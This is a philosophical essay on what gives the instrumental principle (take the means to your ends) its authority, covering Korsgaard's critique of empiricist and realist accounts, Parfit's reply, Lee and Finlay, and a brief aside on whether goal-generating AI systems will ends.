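# The Normativity of Instrumental Reason and Agents That Set Their Own Goals

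## Ends, means and what it is for a principle to bind

Instrumental reason is the part of practical reason (the reason people use to decide what to do) that concerns means and ends. Its central rule, the instrumental principle, is that an agent should take the means she believes necessary to her ends. Jonathan Way's *Instrumental Rationality* gives the example of someone who decides to give up smoking. It would be rational for him to stop buying cigarettes and irrational to do nothing towards quitting.

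Few people dispute the instrumental principle. Philosophers have mostly argued over whether practical reason requires anything more, such as morality or prudence. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, Christine Korsgaard (1997) objected that they had been silent about the principle's foundation. A principle is normative for an agent if it has authority over what she does, so that she goes wrong in ignoring it. It is hard to say what gives the instrumental principle this authority, if anything does.

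### The student and the exam

Suppose a student intends to pass an exam tomorrow. She believes that she will pass only if she intends to study tonight, but she does not intend to study. Philosophers call this means-end incoherence.

Her belief has to be about a necessary means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes someone who intends to go to Alaska and thinks of flying as one way among others. He can refuse to fly without being incoherent, because he may think going by sea is cheaper. The belief also has to be that *intending* the means is necessary. A dentist who intends to pull a tooth may believe that she cannot do it without causing pain, but she need not intend the pain, since she expects to get the tooth out whether or not she intends the pain. She does have to intend to use her instruments. Timing also matters. A new doctoral student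 need not yet intend to file the final paperwork for her degree, because she can trust herself to form that intention when the time comes. The student with an exam tomorrow cannot put off intending to study in this way. Her belief that she must study need not be true, however. If she could pass without studying but is convinced that she cannot, she is just as incoherent.

Something is wrong with her attitudes, but it is difficult to find fault with any one of them. Suppose the exam is optional, and she has good enough reason to take it but would do nothing wrong by skipping it. Then her intention to pass is acceptable, and her belief that she needs to study fits the evidence. Her lack of an intention to study is also acceptable on its own, since nobody has to study for an exam they are free to skip. Only the combination is irrational, and she could fix it by forming an intention to study,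 giving up on the exam, or ceasing to believe that she needs to study.

Most philosophers reject the obvious account of what requires the student to change, which Way calls the simple principle: if you intend an end and believe that some act is necessary for it, you ought to do that act. They object that, at least when "ought" has its ordinary, all-things-considered sense, the principle allows bootstrapping. If the student comes to believe that she can pass only by cheating, the principle implies that she ought to cheat, and that she has brought this about merely by intending to pass. John Broome replies that the requirement applies to the combination of attitudes and leaves her free to drop the exam. This avoids the most direct form of the problem but leaves open what reason she has to comply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is considerable agreement that an agent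 like the student violates *some* requirement. Philosophers still disagree about which requirement it is and whether she ought to meet it.

### Wanting an end and willing it

The student's incoherence depends on her intending to pass. A classmate who would merely like to pass, and who goes to the cinema instead, may be lazy but is not incoherent. Way imagines someone who wants to finish a paper tonight and also wants to see the last showing of a film. She can't do both, so she will fail to take the means to one of the things she wants, and that is not irrational. It would be irrational for her to *intend* both. People want far more than they could ever act on, so if a principle required them to take the means to everything they wanted, everyone would violate it.

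In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, the 18th-century German philosopher Immanuel Kant accordingly wrote of willing an end. English translations have not always kept this word. The one that Philippa Foot quotes in *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* has "desires" where Allen Wood's has "wills". The difference matters because Kant's argument works only for willing. He reasoned that to will something as my own effect is already to think of myself as its cause, and a cause of this sort acts through means. Willing the means is therefore part of willing the end, which is why he called the connection analytic (true in virtue of the concepts involved). In his example from geometry, we need mathematics to show that bisecting a line exactly requires drawing two arcs from its endpoints. But if I know this and completely will to bisect the line, it follows from the nature of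 willing alone that I also will to draw the arcs.

Korsgaard (2024), in *How We Can Be Free*, puts the same thought more plainly: willing an end is setting yourself to cause it, and that is setting yourself to take the means. Wanting has no such structure. A desire for health may well cause a desire to exercise, but this is a fact about psychology, and it does not settle what the person has reason to do. Nor does a willed end need a warm feeling behind it at every moment. Foot describes a man who aims to be a respectable philosopher and ought to get up in the morning and work, though just then the thought of being a respectable philosopher leaves him cold. (Foot says that he "wants" this, but she uses the word broadly enough to cover long-term aims and projects.)

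Kant's argument seems to make the student's case impossible. If willing the end contains willing the means, she cannot really will to pass, because she does not will to study. Some philosophers accept that conclusion, but then the instrumental principle could not guide anyone, because nobody could ever break it. Kant himself added the proviso that whoever wills the end also wills the means "insofar as reason has decisive influence on his actions", and reason evidently does not have that influence on the student. Korsgaard avoids the problem by arguing that willing an end commits the agent to the means, and that people can fail to honour their commitments.

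A separate question is whether an agent who wills an end must also think it good. R. Jay Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, agrees that no one has to take the means to what she merely happens to desire. But he points out that people can be very skilled at pursuing ends they do not endorse, and cites how good many of us are at procrastinating. This seems right about people, and it is a problem for any account on which willing an end includes approving of it. In what follows, to will an end is to set oneself to bring it about, whatever one thinks of its merits.

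### Hypothetical and categorical imperatives

Kant defines an imperative as the formula of a command of reason, expressed by the word "ought". Imperatives apply only to a will that does not always do what reason shows to be good. A perfectly good will would need none, since it would already want what reason recommends.

Kant divided imperatives into two kinds. A hypothetical imperative presents an action as good for the sake of something else that the agent wills or might will. An example is "If you will to pass the exam, study." A categorical imperative presents an action as necessary in itself, without reference to any further end. Kant's example is that you ought not to make a lying promise. He added that an imperative's wording alone does not show which kind it is. The rule against lying promises is categorical only if the lie is wrong in itself. If the point of the rule is that a liar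 who is found out will lose other people's trust, it is advice about self-interest and therefore hypothetical.

Hypothetical imperatives differ in practice from categorical ones because, as Kant wrote, "we can always be rid of the precept if we give up the aim." A student who withdraws from the exam no longer has to study for it, but a borrower tempted to lie about repaying a loan cannot escape the duty not to lie by announcing that he has stopped caring about honesty. Foot finds the same contrast in ordinary speech. Someone who has told a traveller that he should take a certain train will take back the "should" on learning that the traveller has decided to go somewhere else, whereas no one takes back a moral "should" because the other person has different plans.

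Kant thought hypothetical imperatives needed hardly any explanation and concentrated on categorical ones. Korsgaard thinks this was a mistake. The particular instruction to study lapses when the student gives up the exam, but the general principle, "take the means to your ends", still applies to her next end and to everyone else's ends. Korsgaard calls this principle the formal hypothetical imperative, but observes that it is not itself hypothetical, since it holds for every rational agent without condition. If she is right, the authority of the instrumental principle needs explaining as much as the authority of morality does.

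Showing that a principle applies unconditionally does not show that it binds in the sense that matters. Foot's example is etiquette, whose rules apply to people whatever their ends. A guest should answer a third-person invitation in the third person even if he thinks the rule is nonsense. A club secretary who has told a member not to bring ladies into the smoking room does not say he was mistaken when he hears that the member resigns tomorrow. Yet the guest can reasonably ask why he should care about the rule, and he may have no reason to. Foot aimed this argument at morality, which she thought was no more inescapable than etiquette. She did not aim it at instrumental reason, and she thought that a man who frustrates his own ends does act irrationally. But the same question arises for instrumental reason, since even granting that the student falls under the instrumental principle, one can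 ask what reason she has to comply with it.

### Coherence and reasons

Much of the debate depends on distinguishing whether an agent's attitudes fit together from whether she has reason to hold them. A reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an attitude or an act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) calls the fit between attitudes "structural rationality" and responsiveness to reasons "substantive rationality". Assessing each requires different evidence. An onlooker can tell that the student is incoherent just from a list of what she intends and believes. To judge whether she has good reason to sit the exam, he would have to know what the qualification is worth, how likely she is to pass and what else she could do with her time.

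An agent can be perfectly coherent and still intend to do something they have strong reason not to do. In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a madman wants above all to start a nuclear war and intends to start one. He knows that pressing a certain button is both necessary and sufficient, and he intends to press it. His attitudes are fully coherent, yet most people would say that he has every reason not to press the button. Kant made a similar point when he wrote that a physician's directions for curing a man and a poisoner's directions for killing him are of equal worth as instructions for reaching an end.

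On some theories of reasons, the madman ought to press the button, because what people ought to do depends only on what would satisfy their strongest desires. Even on these theories, a person can have coherent intentions that he ought not to act on. A man who wants health more than anything else may still, out of habit, intend to smoke and reach for his lighter. His intention to light up fits his intention to smoke, but given his strongest desire, he ought to do neither.

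It is irrational not to intend the means one believes necessary to one's ends. Stephen Darwall argued in 1983 that this does not show that people's ends give them reasons. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of his example, Jo intends to kill Jay as violently as possible and believes that this requires a cleaver. If being irrational meant ignoring a reason, Jo would acquire a strong reason to use the cleaver simply by deciding on the murder. Darwall held instead that Jo's failure to intend the means is a failure of coherence, which implies nothing about Jo's reasons.

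That answers the cleaver case, but it doesn't explain why the student should mind being incoherent if her incoherence implies nothing about what she has reason to do. A madman who intends the war but cannot bring himself to intend to press the button is just as incoherent as she is, and nobody thinks he should become coherent by pressing it. Niko Kolodny takes this argument further and doubts that there is any reason to be coherent as such. Other philosophers dispute the distinction between being coherent and responding to reasons. Some of them argue that responding to the reasons one's evidence makes available is just a broader kind of coherence among mental states, so the two are not separate questions.

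### Self-legislation

Korsgaard looks for the authority of the instrumental principle in the agent's autonomy, a term she takes from Kant. Kant complained that earlier moral philosophers had seen that duty binds people to laws but had looked for the source of those laws outside the person's own will. They then needed some interest to explain why anyone would obey, which always made duty conditional on that interest. Kant held instead that a rational agent is subject only to laws that she gives herself as a rational being and that hold for every other rational being. This is self-legislation, or autonomy. Heteronomy is the opposite condition, in which something outside the agent's reason governs her, as when a man keeps his promises only for fear of losing his credit.

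Self-legislation in this sense is much more than picking a goal. Kant held that the ends people set at their own discretion have only relative worth and can ground only hypothetical imperatives. The student who decides to pass her exam has set herself an end, but we need further argument to show that she has given herself a law.

AI systems that generate goals raise the question again, because they appear to do some of what the student does without obviously willing anything. Kant thought that a being could reason with great skill about the means to its ends and never suspect that there was a moral law. Korsgaard cites this possibility in order to reject it. A machine that chose its own goals might be such a being, or it might have no ends in the relevant sense, and then even the instrumental principle would not bind it.

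## Two explanations of the principle that Korsgaard rejects

Korsgaard's 1997 paper discusses two traditional explanations of why the student should study if she intends to pass. Empiricists, who follow the 18th-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, start from what the student wants. Rationalists, whom Korsgaard also calls realists, hold that it is simply a fact that people ought to take the means to their ends, whatever they want or will. Korsgaard objects that empiricists can explain why people are moved to take the means, but not how a principle could guide them in doing so. Realists, she thinks, can explain how the principle could guide people, but not why people would be moved to follow it.

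### Ends as strongest desires

The desire-based account is attractive because it seems to need only ordinary psychology. People want things and form beliefs about how to get them, and these desires and beliefs together move them to act.

Korsgaard argues that nobody could violate the instrumental principle on this account, so it could not guide anyone. According to the empiricist, a person's end is whatever she most wants, and her actions show what she most wants. If the student goes to the cinema instead of studying, she must have wanted to see the film more than she wanted to pass. Passing was therefore not her end, so she has not failed to take the means to her end. Her end was to see the film, and she took the means to it by buying a ticket. The same reasoning applies whatever she does.

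Korsgaard illustrates the problem with a man named Howard, who is in his thirties and needs a course of injections now to live past fifty. He refuses because he has a horror of injections. He has no secret wish to die young, and he would have the treatment if he were not afraid. Most people would say that fear is making Howard irrational, because it stops him from doing what is necessary for something he wants. The empiricist cannot say this, because on the empiricist's view Howard's refusal shows that he most wants to avoid the injections, and refusing them is an effective way to do that.

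An empiricist might reply that Howard ought to care more about living longer. That may be true, but it goes beyond the instrumental principle because it is a claim about which ends to have. Hume himself denied that reason requires people to prefer their greater good to a lesser one.

Korsgaard's (1999) discussion of a heroin addict in *The Myth of Egoism* counts against the more tempting claim that Howard does not *really* want to avoid the injections. She compares the addict with a woman who mistakes a glass of white vinegar for vodka. The woman really does not want to drink what is in her glass, and she will put it down once someone tells her what it is. But the addict may know exactly what heroin will do to him and want it anyway. Anyone who insists that he does not really want it must mean that wanting it is irrational, and the instrumental principle does not imply that. Howard is like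 the addict in this respect, because he has made no mistake about the injections that a doctor could correct.

The woman with the vinegar has made a mistake, but her action makes sense from her own point of view. Korsgaard distinguishes such mistakes from "true practical irrationality", in which a person violates a principle of practical reason. Russell explains in *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism* that Korsgaard had earlier applied this idea to people who fail to choose obvious and readily available means to their ends. These people recognise a reason but do not respond to it. On the desire-based account, there are no such people, and anyone who appears to be one has either misjudged the means or stopped having the end.

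If that were so, the instrumental principle would only describe how people behave when they think an action will serve their ends. Telling someone that she ought to see a dentist about her tooth would only predict that she would want to go if she understood how going would help her. Korsgaard compares this with saying that a man who left the office an hour ago ought to be home by now. If he is not home, something has gone wrong, but not necessarily in his reasoning. Being predictable also does not make behaviour rational. If people reliably cried and stamped their feet when criticised, it would not follow that reason requires them to.

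This argument defeats any account on which a person's behaviour settles what her ends are. A more careful empiricist could say that Howard's end is what he would want most after thinking calmly about the facts. Howard could then have a longer life as his end and still refuse the injections. But the empiricist would have to explain why Howard, who is afraid, should act on the desire he would have if he were calm. Derek Parfit, in *Normativity*, raises a related difficulty for W. D. Falk, who thought that people ought to do what they would be irresistibly moved to do after reflecting on the facts. If reflection left someone with an irresistible impulse to eat light bulbs, he would be rationally obliged to eat them on Falk's view. Parfit was a realist and rejected Korsgaard's theory, but he agreed with her that empiricists cannot explain how instrumental reasons guide people.

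### Must it be possible to violate a principle?

Korsgaard's argument assumes that a principle is normative for someone only if she can go wrong with respect to it. In *The Error Condition*, Fix calls this the error condition and uses it to separate normative principles from descriptive ones. If fruit falls faster than a proposed law of gravity allows, the proposed law is false, whereas someone who drives on the left on Route 66 is in the wrong and American traffic law is unaffected.

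It is less clear who must be able to go wrong, and how. Douglas Lavin distinguished three versions of the condition in *Practical Reason and the Possibility of Error* (2004), which Fix discusses at length:

- On the logical version, some kind of action must count as violating the principle, even if this particular agent could never do it.
- On the weak imperatival version, the agent herself must be able to do such an action, and it does not matter why she does it. She might do it because of a false belief.
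- On the strong imperatival version, she must be able to violate the principle through a failure that is practical in its own right and does not derive from bad theoretical reasoning.

Lavin attributed the strong version to Korsgaard and argued that it conflicts with her explanation of why agents are committed to following the principles of practical reason. She thinks they are committed because being able to act consists partly in being able to follow those principles. Lavin argued that if being able to act consisted equally in being able to violate them, it would no longer commit anyone to following them. He also thought the strong version rules out a perfectly rational agent who is subject to principles and always acts correctly. He therefore defended the logical version.

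Fix thinks Lavin misdiagnosed the problem. In his view, the mistake is to treat violating a principle as a second activity, alongside complying with it. Someone who tries to add 36 and 18 and gets 2 has exercised his ordinary capacity to add, though badly, and not a special capacity for adding wrongly. If Fix is right, the student can fail to take the means to her end without having any power whose function is to fail.

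Korsgaard does not need to win this dispute to refute the empiricist who identifies a person's ends by her behaviour. On that account, no possible agent could violate the instrumental principle, so the account does not satisfy even Lavin's logical version. The strong version matters only if the empiricist changes the principle to "take the means that will *in fact* achieve your ends". The woman with the vinegar violates this principle, but only because she is wrong about what is in the glass. Korsgaard would say that such errors are not enough to make the principle one of practical reason, and a defender of the logical version could disagree. But the change does not help with Howard, who knows the facts about his treatment. If avoiding injections is his end, he complies with the new principle just as he did with the old one.

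The error condition can also be a problem for Korsgaard. Stephen Finlay argues in *Against All Reason?* (2010) that it must be reasonable to expect people to comply with an instrumental norm, and that it must also be possible for them to violate it. He surveys several interpretations of the norm, including Korsgaard's, and finds that each meets only one of these criteria. He suggests that there is no instrumental norm of reason. Korsgaard's own explanation therefore has to allow for someone who wills an end and does not take the means.

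### Was Hume a sceptic?

Hume thought that reason could influence conduct in only two ways. People can use it to learn that something they would want exists, or to discover causes and effects and so learn how to get what they want. In one of his examples, a man who desires a fruit because he believes it tastes excellent loses the desire when he learns that it does not. Hume concluded that a desire can be called unreasonable only when it rests on a false judgement, and that even then, strictly speaking, only the judgement is unreasonable.

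Many philosophers have read this as the classic statement of instrumentalism, the view that practical reason is only about how to achieve one's ends. Korsgaard reads it as scepticism about practical reason altogether. If every apparent failure to take the means is either a false judgement or a change of desire, then Hume has no instrumental principle for anyone to violate. Reason gives Howard information about injections, and he is either moved by it or not. There is no further question of whether he responded rationally. Elijah Millgram also denies that Hume was an instrumentalist, arguing in *Was Hume a Humean?* (1995) that the view of practical reasoning in Hume's *Treatise* is far more minimal.

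Kieran Setiya objected to the sceptical reading in *Hume on Practical Reason* (2004). Persu, in *Instrumentelle Rationalität und Skeptizismus*, sets out Setiya's argument and finds it more convincing than the sceptical reading. Hume argued that reason does not make people expect the future to resemble the past, but he never suggested that they should stop expecting it. Setiya thinks Hume's remarks about action are similar to this treatment of causal inference. Hume used the word "reason" narrowly, for the discovery of truth and falsehood, and he thought that desires and actions are neither true nor false. He could still assess how people get from their feelings and beliefs to their actions, and according to Setiya he did so by the standards of ethical virtue. Hume's virtues include prudence, industry and enterprise. He could therefore criticise Howard for lacking prudence, although he would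 not say that Howard had acted against reason.

Setiya may well be right about Hume, but his reading gives little help to a defender of the desire-based account. On that reading, we can't judge whether a person reasons well about what to do without considering what she is reasoning about, and someone who efficiently pursues a vicious end does not reason well. Persu reports that Setiya calls the position "a radical anti-instrumentalism". Setiya defends Hume against the charge of scepticism by crediting him with ethical standards, but instrumentalists hoped to explain practical reason without such standards. So even if Korsgaard has misread Hume, her argument against the instrumentalists is unaffected.

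### The principle as an independent fact

Realists can easily say that Howard has reason to have the injections whatever he most wants, and that he is wrong to refuse them. Henry Sidgwick held a view of this kind, and so did Thomas Nagel in his later work. For them, being rational means responding to truths about what there is reason to do.

Suppose it is a fact, independent of the student's will, that she has reason to do whatever promotes her ends. Korsgaard asks, "Why must she care about that fact?" A realist could answer by defining a rational person as one who responds to reasons, but Korsgaard thinks this makes realism trivial and leaves the connection between the person and the fact unexplained.

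Her objection follows the pattern of Lewis Carroll's 1895 dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*. The Tortoise accepts the two premises of a simple argument in geometry but not its conclusion. Achilles asks him to accept as well that if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise agrees, adds this to his premises, and still does not draw the conclusion. Achilles now has to ask him to accept that if all three premises are true, the conclusion must be true, and so on without end. Philosophers usually conclude that a rule of inference cannot be just one more premise, and that at some point the Tortoise has to stop adding premises and infer something from the ones he has.

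The student can be as stubborn as the Tortoise. Suppose she accepts the following:

1. I intend to pass the exam.
2. I will pass only if I intend to study.
3. People ought to take the means they believe necessary to their ends.

She still does not intend to study. A realist might add that people ought to do what the third statement requires of them. She can accept this too and still not intend to study, because she has to apply each new fact, and she has failed to apply what she already accepts. Korsgaard concludes that whatever connects a rational agent to facts about reasons cannot be another independent fact, and she looks for the connection in the agent's own will.

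James Dreier and Peter Railton published papers in the same volume as Korsgaard's that draw a different conclusion from the Tortoise. Jollimore (2005), in *Why Is Instrumental Rationality Rational*, quotes Dreier's version of the instrumental principle, on which anyone who desires something and believes that an action will achieve it ought to do that action. Dreier imagines a woman, Ann, who does not follow this rule, and asks whether giving her a desire to follow it would help. It would not, because she would have one more desire, and could believe that a certain action would satisfy it, but would still need the rule to get from there to acting. The regress therefore arises for desires as well as facts. Dreier concludes that the rule has a special status: its authority cannot depend on Ann's wanting to follow it, because without it no reason could lead her to act. Jollimore points out that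 Ann does not have to acknowledge the rule explicitly, but she has to be motivated to act as it requires. Railton similarly argues that reasoning about what to do cannot be entirely hypothetical, because a person who first had to adopt the end of taking means to her ends would never get started.

If this is the right moral, the regress shows that following the instrumental principle is different from believing it, but not that there is no fact to believe. Carroll's dialogue gives no reason to doubt that the Tortoise's conclusion follows from his premises, and a realist can likewise say that the student ought to study whether or not she acts on that fact. Dreier's argument may show that Ann could not act for reasons at all if she *never* followed the rule. But the student usually does follow it, and the argument does not explain what is wrong with her failing to do so tonight.

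### Parfit's reply

Parfit argues that Korsgaard's question, "Why must she care?", can be understood in two ways and that neither is a problem for realists.

Korsgaard might want an explanation of how knowing a fact about reasons could move someone to act. If her objection is that the fact might fail to move someone, Parfit replies that she accepts this possibility herself. She has called the claim that people are always motivated by the reasons they acknowledge a "strange idea", and her case against the empiricists requires that they sometimes are not. She might still ask how such a fact ever moves anyone. Against Clarke, an 18th-century realist who compared moral truths to mathematical ones, she objected that people do not live, kill and die for mathematical truths. Parfit answers that it is no mystery when people accept the conclusion of a proof because they believe they ought to, and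 he finds it no more mysterious when people do what they believe they ought to do.

Korsgaard might instead want a justification. In that case, Parfit answers that if the student has reasons to pass, those are also reasons to care whether her actions will help her pass. If Korsgaard asks why the student should do what she has most reason to do, he thinks nothing is left to justify: "If we have a reason, we have a reason." Justification can end in a normative truth that could not have been false, such as the truth that we have reason to relieve suffering.

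Parfit suspects that Korsgaard finds this unsatisfying because she treats normativity as a kind of motivating force. He borrows a test from Bernard Williams to show that this would be a mistake, since a requirement, unlike a psychological necessity, can be violated. Suppose someone says that she must keep a promise, and then breaks it. What she said may still be true if she meant that she was required to keep it, but not if she meant that she was incapable of letting her friend down. This is very close to Korsgaard's own objection to the empiricists. She would agree that "I can't help it" does not give a reason, so her appeal to the will must be more than a claim about what people cannot resist.

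Parfit's reply seems right about justification. If the student knows that she has decisive reason to study, she cannot sensibly ask for a further reason to study. But the student who resembles the Tortoise accepts every justification without asking for more, and still does not form the intention to study. Parfit would call her irrational, and he agrees that practical reasoning should not end with beliefs, but he says little about how a rational person gets from believing that she ought to study to intending to do it. He therefore leaves that part of Korsgaard's challenge unanswered. His reply also depends on there being irreducibly normative truths, which he does not try to prove in this essay. He concedes that if there are none, Korsgaard's account may be the best anyone can hope to defend.

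The realist's explanation also does not cover people who have no good reason to pursue their ends. The student's reasons to pass give her reasons to study, but Jo has no reason to murder Jay, and so none to use the cleaver. Yet Jo would still be incoherent in intending the murder but not the means. A realist could say it is a separate truth that people ought to be coherent whatever their ends are. Korsgaard's question would then be much harder to dismiss, because Jo's reasons all count against the murder, and none of them explains why Jo should care about pursuing it coherently.

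## Willing an end as giving oneself a law

Korsgaard's own account has to avoid the problems she finds in empiricism and realism. It must allow that the student can fail to follow the instrumental principle, and explain why the principle still binds her when she does. Korsgaard answers that a person who wills an end has already placed herself under the principle, because to will an end is to give oneself a law.

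### Making a commitment and honouring it

Kant's claim that whoever wills the end wills the means seems to rule out the student's failure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests reading Kant as claiming only that if someone wills an end, rationality *requires* her to will the means. This reading allows for the failure, but it also turns Kant's explanation of the instrumental principle into a restatement of it.

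According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Korsgaard finds two explanations in Kant's work of why people ought to take the means to their ends, and she accepts only the later one. The earlier explanation, which she finds in the *Groundwork*, is that a perfectly rational agent would do so. But the student is not perfectly rational, and she could ask why she should imitate someone who is.

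On the later explanation, to will an end is to commit oneself to bringing it about, and therefore to taking the means. A person can will an end without honouring this commitment, just as a man who promises to return a book and then keeps the book has still made a promise. We can complain about him because he made it. When the student decided to pass the exam, she committed herself to doing what passing would take, and if she goes to the cinema tonight, she fails to honour that commitment.

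This also lets Korsgaard answer the question she put to the realists. The demand that the student study comes from her own decision to pass, so she does not have to discover a fact about what people ought to do and then find a reason to care about it. She can give up the exam, but as long as she is set on passing, she cannot treat the demand as irrelevant to her.

Korsgaard calls the decision a law because it has to govern what the student does later, when she may want something else more. She also claims that willing an end "in a sense makes it good", at least from the point of view of the person who wills it. Wallace's procrastinators are a problem for this claim. Suppose a man decides, against his own judgement, to spend the night playing a video game, and then cannot be bothered to charge the controller. He is as incoherent as the student, though he sees nothing good in his end. Korsgaard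 could drop the claim about goodness and keep the claim about commitment, since the man did commit himself to playing, whatever he thinks of it. But she would then lose a premise of her argument that practical reason must also govern people's ends.

It is also unclear to what extent someone who does not take the means still wills the end. Korsgaard writes in the 1997 paper that people who do not follow the instrumental principle "are not willing the end at all" (quoted in Kong 2012, *The Normative Source of Kantian Hypothetical Imperatives*). If she means this literally, failure is impossible after all. She is more careful in *How We Can Be Free*, where she says that the principle is constitutive of willing and that some attempts at willing do not meet the standards that willing sets.

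A constitutive principle, in this sense, is one that an activity must be subject to, though not always satisfy, in order to be an activity of a certain kind. Korsgaard's usual example is building a house. Someone who is not trying to make a structure that can give shelter is not building a house. But a builder who leaves a hole in the roof has built a house badly, rather than done some other job well. Likewise, the student wills to pass, but she does it badly.

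### Finlay and Lee on whether anyone can fail

Some philosophers deny that anyone can will an end in this defective way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names Stephen Finlay and Wooram Lee as defenders of the view that means-end incoherence is impossible. Lee (2020), in *The Real Myth of Coherence*, defends this view by distinguishing attitudes that a person is currently using from attitudes that she merely has in store. Someone asleep may intend to fly to Rome in June, but her intention is dispositional, meaning that it is not doing anything at the moment. An intention becomes occurrent when she uses it to settle what to do, for instance by checking her passport. (She need not be conscious of the intention for it to be occurrent.)

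Lee then argues in two steps:

1. Occurrent attitudes always cohere. If someone is actively treating it as settled that she will reach an end, and is actively treating a certain means as necessary, we cannot make sense of the claim that she does not intend the means.
2. People are subject to requirements of coherence only when all the relevant attitudes are occurrent. Violating a requirement of rationality always leaves a person open to criticism, and people are sometimes blameless when an attitude they are not using conflicts with another.

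It follows that anyone subject to these requirements satisfies them. The requirements therefore describe what intending is rather than prescribe what anyone should do.

One of Broome's examples, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites against Hume, is a good test of the first step. A man knows that his hotel is on fire and that he can escape only by intending to go through the open window. He intends to live, but he sits on the windowsill singing happily until the flames reach him. Broome considers this a clear case of instrumental irrationality. Lee could reply that we don't understand the description, because it is hard to see why a man giving any thought to how to survive would stay on the windowsill. It does seem more natural to say that he has stopped intending to live, or has somehow suspended the intention. Cases of depression are less favourable to Lee. A depressed woman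 who intends to catch a train may lie in bed watching the clock, aware that she has to get up, and it would be strange to tell her that she has no active intention to catch it.

Korsgaard can reply more directly to the second step. Suppose the student forgets about studying because she is taking her sister to hospital. Nobody would criticise her, and Lee infers that she violates no requirement. Korsgaard could say that the student has broken her commitment but has an excellent excuse, just as a man who misses an appointment because of an accident has still missed it. Lee assumes that irrationality, like blameworthiness, always reflects badly on a person. He allows readers to treat his conclusion as conditional on that assumption, which Korsgaard does not have to accept.

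Lee thinks people are sometimes irrational, but that when we call people like the student irrational, we mean that they are responding badly to their reasons. That may be true of the student, but it doesn't explain how Jo is irrational, since Jo has no reason to commit the murder. On Lee's view, Jo's only fault is intending to kill Jay. Many philosophers think that Jo makes a second mistake by intending the murder without intending the means, and Korsgaard can at least say what that mistake is.

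In *Against All Reason?*, Finlay proposes replacing the general instrumental norm with separate requirements, each arising from a desire for an end and requiring the agent to pursue the means. This avoids the problem of how anyone could violate the general norm. But it appears to require the student's classmate, who would merely like to pass, to study as well, even though the difference between wanting and willing set the student's case apart.

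### The agent who is always derailed

Korsgaard also argues for the instrumental principle by considering people who never follow it. She imagines always letting herself be "derailed by timidity, idleness, or depression" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Suppose the student lived like this. On Monday she decides to study but feels tired and watches television. On Tuesday she decides to ring her father but loses her nerve. On Wednesday she decides to go for a run but stays in bed. Each desire moves her until a stronger one takes over, and her decisions never make any difference.

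Korsgaard says that a person who gives in to every passing desire never really wills an end. A will would have to be able to hold out against such desires, and nothing in her does. Her will is then no different from the desires at work in her, so she does not exist as an agent. The empiricists take everyone to be much like her. Korsgaard concludes that she must conform to the instrumental principle to be an agent at all.

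The actual student, though, usually does what her ends require, and one evening at the cinema will not change that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kolodny and Robert Shaver therefore object that Korsgaard's argument gives people a reason to conform on a particular occasion only if they have failed on enough other occasions to put their agency at risk. Very few people are in that position. Korsgaard's reasoning would also require a man with a full head of hair to keep every hair, because he would be bald if he lost them all.

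Korsgaard might reply that her argument applies to each occasion separately. If only the strength of the student's desires determines what she does tonight, then she isn't exercising her will tonight, even if she does on other nights. But it is then unclear whether she still wills to pass. If she doesn't, she violates nothing, and Korsgaard ends up agreeing with Finlay and Lee. If she does, her mistake in going to the cinema is that she breaks her commitment, and the point about her existence as an agent adds nothing to that explanation.

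Another reply is that if the student lets herself off studying because she would rather see a film, she could let herself off anything whenever a contrary desire was stronger, and someone who always accepted that excuse would never will anything. This is a good argument against adopting the excuse as a policy, but the student may have no such policy. She may think she has no excuse and buy a ticket anyway.

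The objection therefore succeeds. The argument about the derailed agent makes it plausible that a being must generally take the means to its ends to have ends at all, but not that there is something wrong with every lapse. Joseph Raz's view fits this more modest result. He thinks that incoherence is a sign that someone's rational capacities are not working well, and that people need not have a reason to function well every time. If a man cannot give up his intention to kill his boss, nothing is gained by his pursuing it competently. Korsgaard wants a principle that applies to the student tonight, so she has to rely on the claim that willing an end commits a person to the means.

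### The will as a cause

Nearly three decades after her first paper on the subject, Korsgaard suggested why Kant had found hypothetical imperatives easy to explain. Kant worried about how the categorical imperative could motivate anyone, because he could not see how a mere thought containing nothing sensible could produce a feeling of pleasure or displeasure. He had no such worry about hypothetical imperatives, so Korsgaard infers that he took their force to come from desire. On this view, someone who wants to be healthy is moved to exercise by that desire.

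She thinks this was a mistake, and that Kant's own distinction between willing and wanting shows why. Only willing an end gives people a reason to take the means. They sometimes want an end they cannot will, and then they have no such reason. They can also have a reason to take the means to an end they do not want. If there were a duty to look after one's health, for example, people who did not care about their health would still have a reason to exercise.

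Korsgaard argues that people do not will ends on their own but will actions for the sake of ends, such as exercising in order to be healthy. A woman's desire to be healthy may lead her to consider doing this, but it does not give her a reason to exercise until she makes it her will to be healthy. Korsgaard is answering the objection that desire must matter more than this, because a woman no longer has to exercise if she finds it so unpleasant that she stops wanting to be healthy, or decides that health is not worth the trouble. Kant also doesn't think that people adopt ends just because they desire them. He thinks they do so on the principle that satisfying the desire will make them happy, or because the end is a duty.

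Korsgaard adds that hypothetical imperatives command only when both the end and the means are morally permissible. This has the welcome result that nothing commands Jo to use the cleaver. But it is hard to reconcile with her claim that all rational beings must unconditionally take the means to the ends they will. She might appeal to her view that no one can fully will, as their own, a principle that puts self-love before morality. Jo's willing would then be defective from the start. That would explain why nothing commands Jo to use the cleaver, but it would no longer be clear why Jo makes a *further* mistake by not intending to use it.

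The unconditional principle, which Korsgaard calls the formal hypothetical imperative, does not by itself require any particular action. She says the same of the formal categorical imperative, which is to act only on principles that one can will as universal laws. She regards both as part of the logic of practical reason, as principles for working out what to do from one's situation and desires.

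Thomas Hill argued in *The Hypothetical Imperative* (1973) that the general principle about means is itself hypothetical. Like Korsgaard after him, he held that any fully rational person would follow it, that it is a strict requirement, and that we can establish it without knowing what human beings happen to want. But he called an imperative hypothetical if it cannot yield specific instructions until we know a person's ends, and this one cannot. Korsgaard disagrees, though she does not go through his argument in detail.

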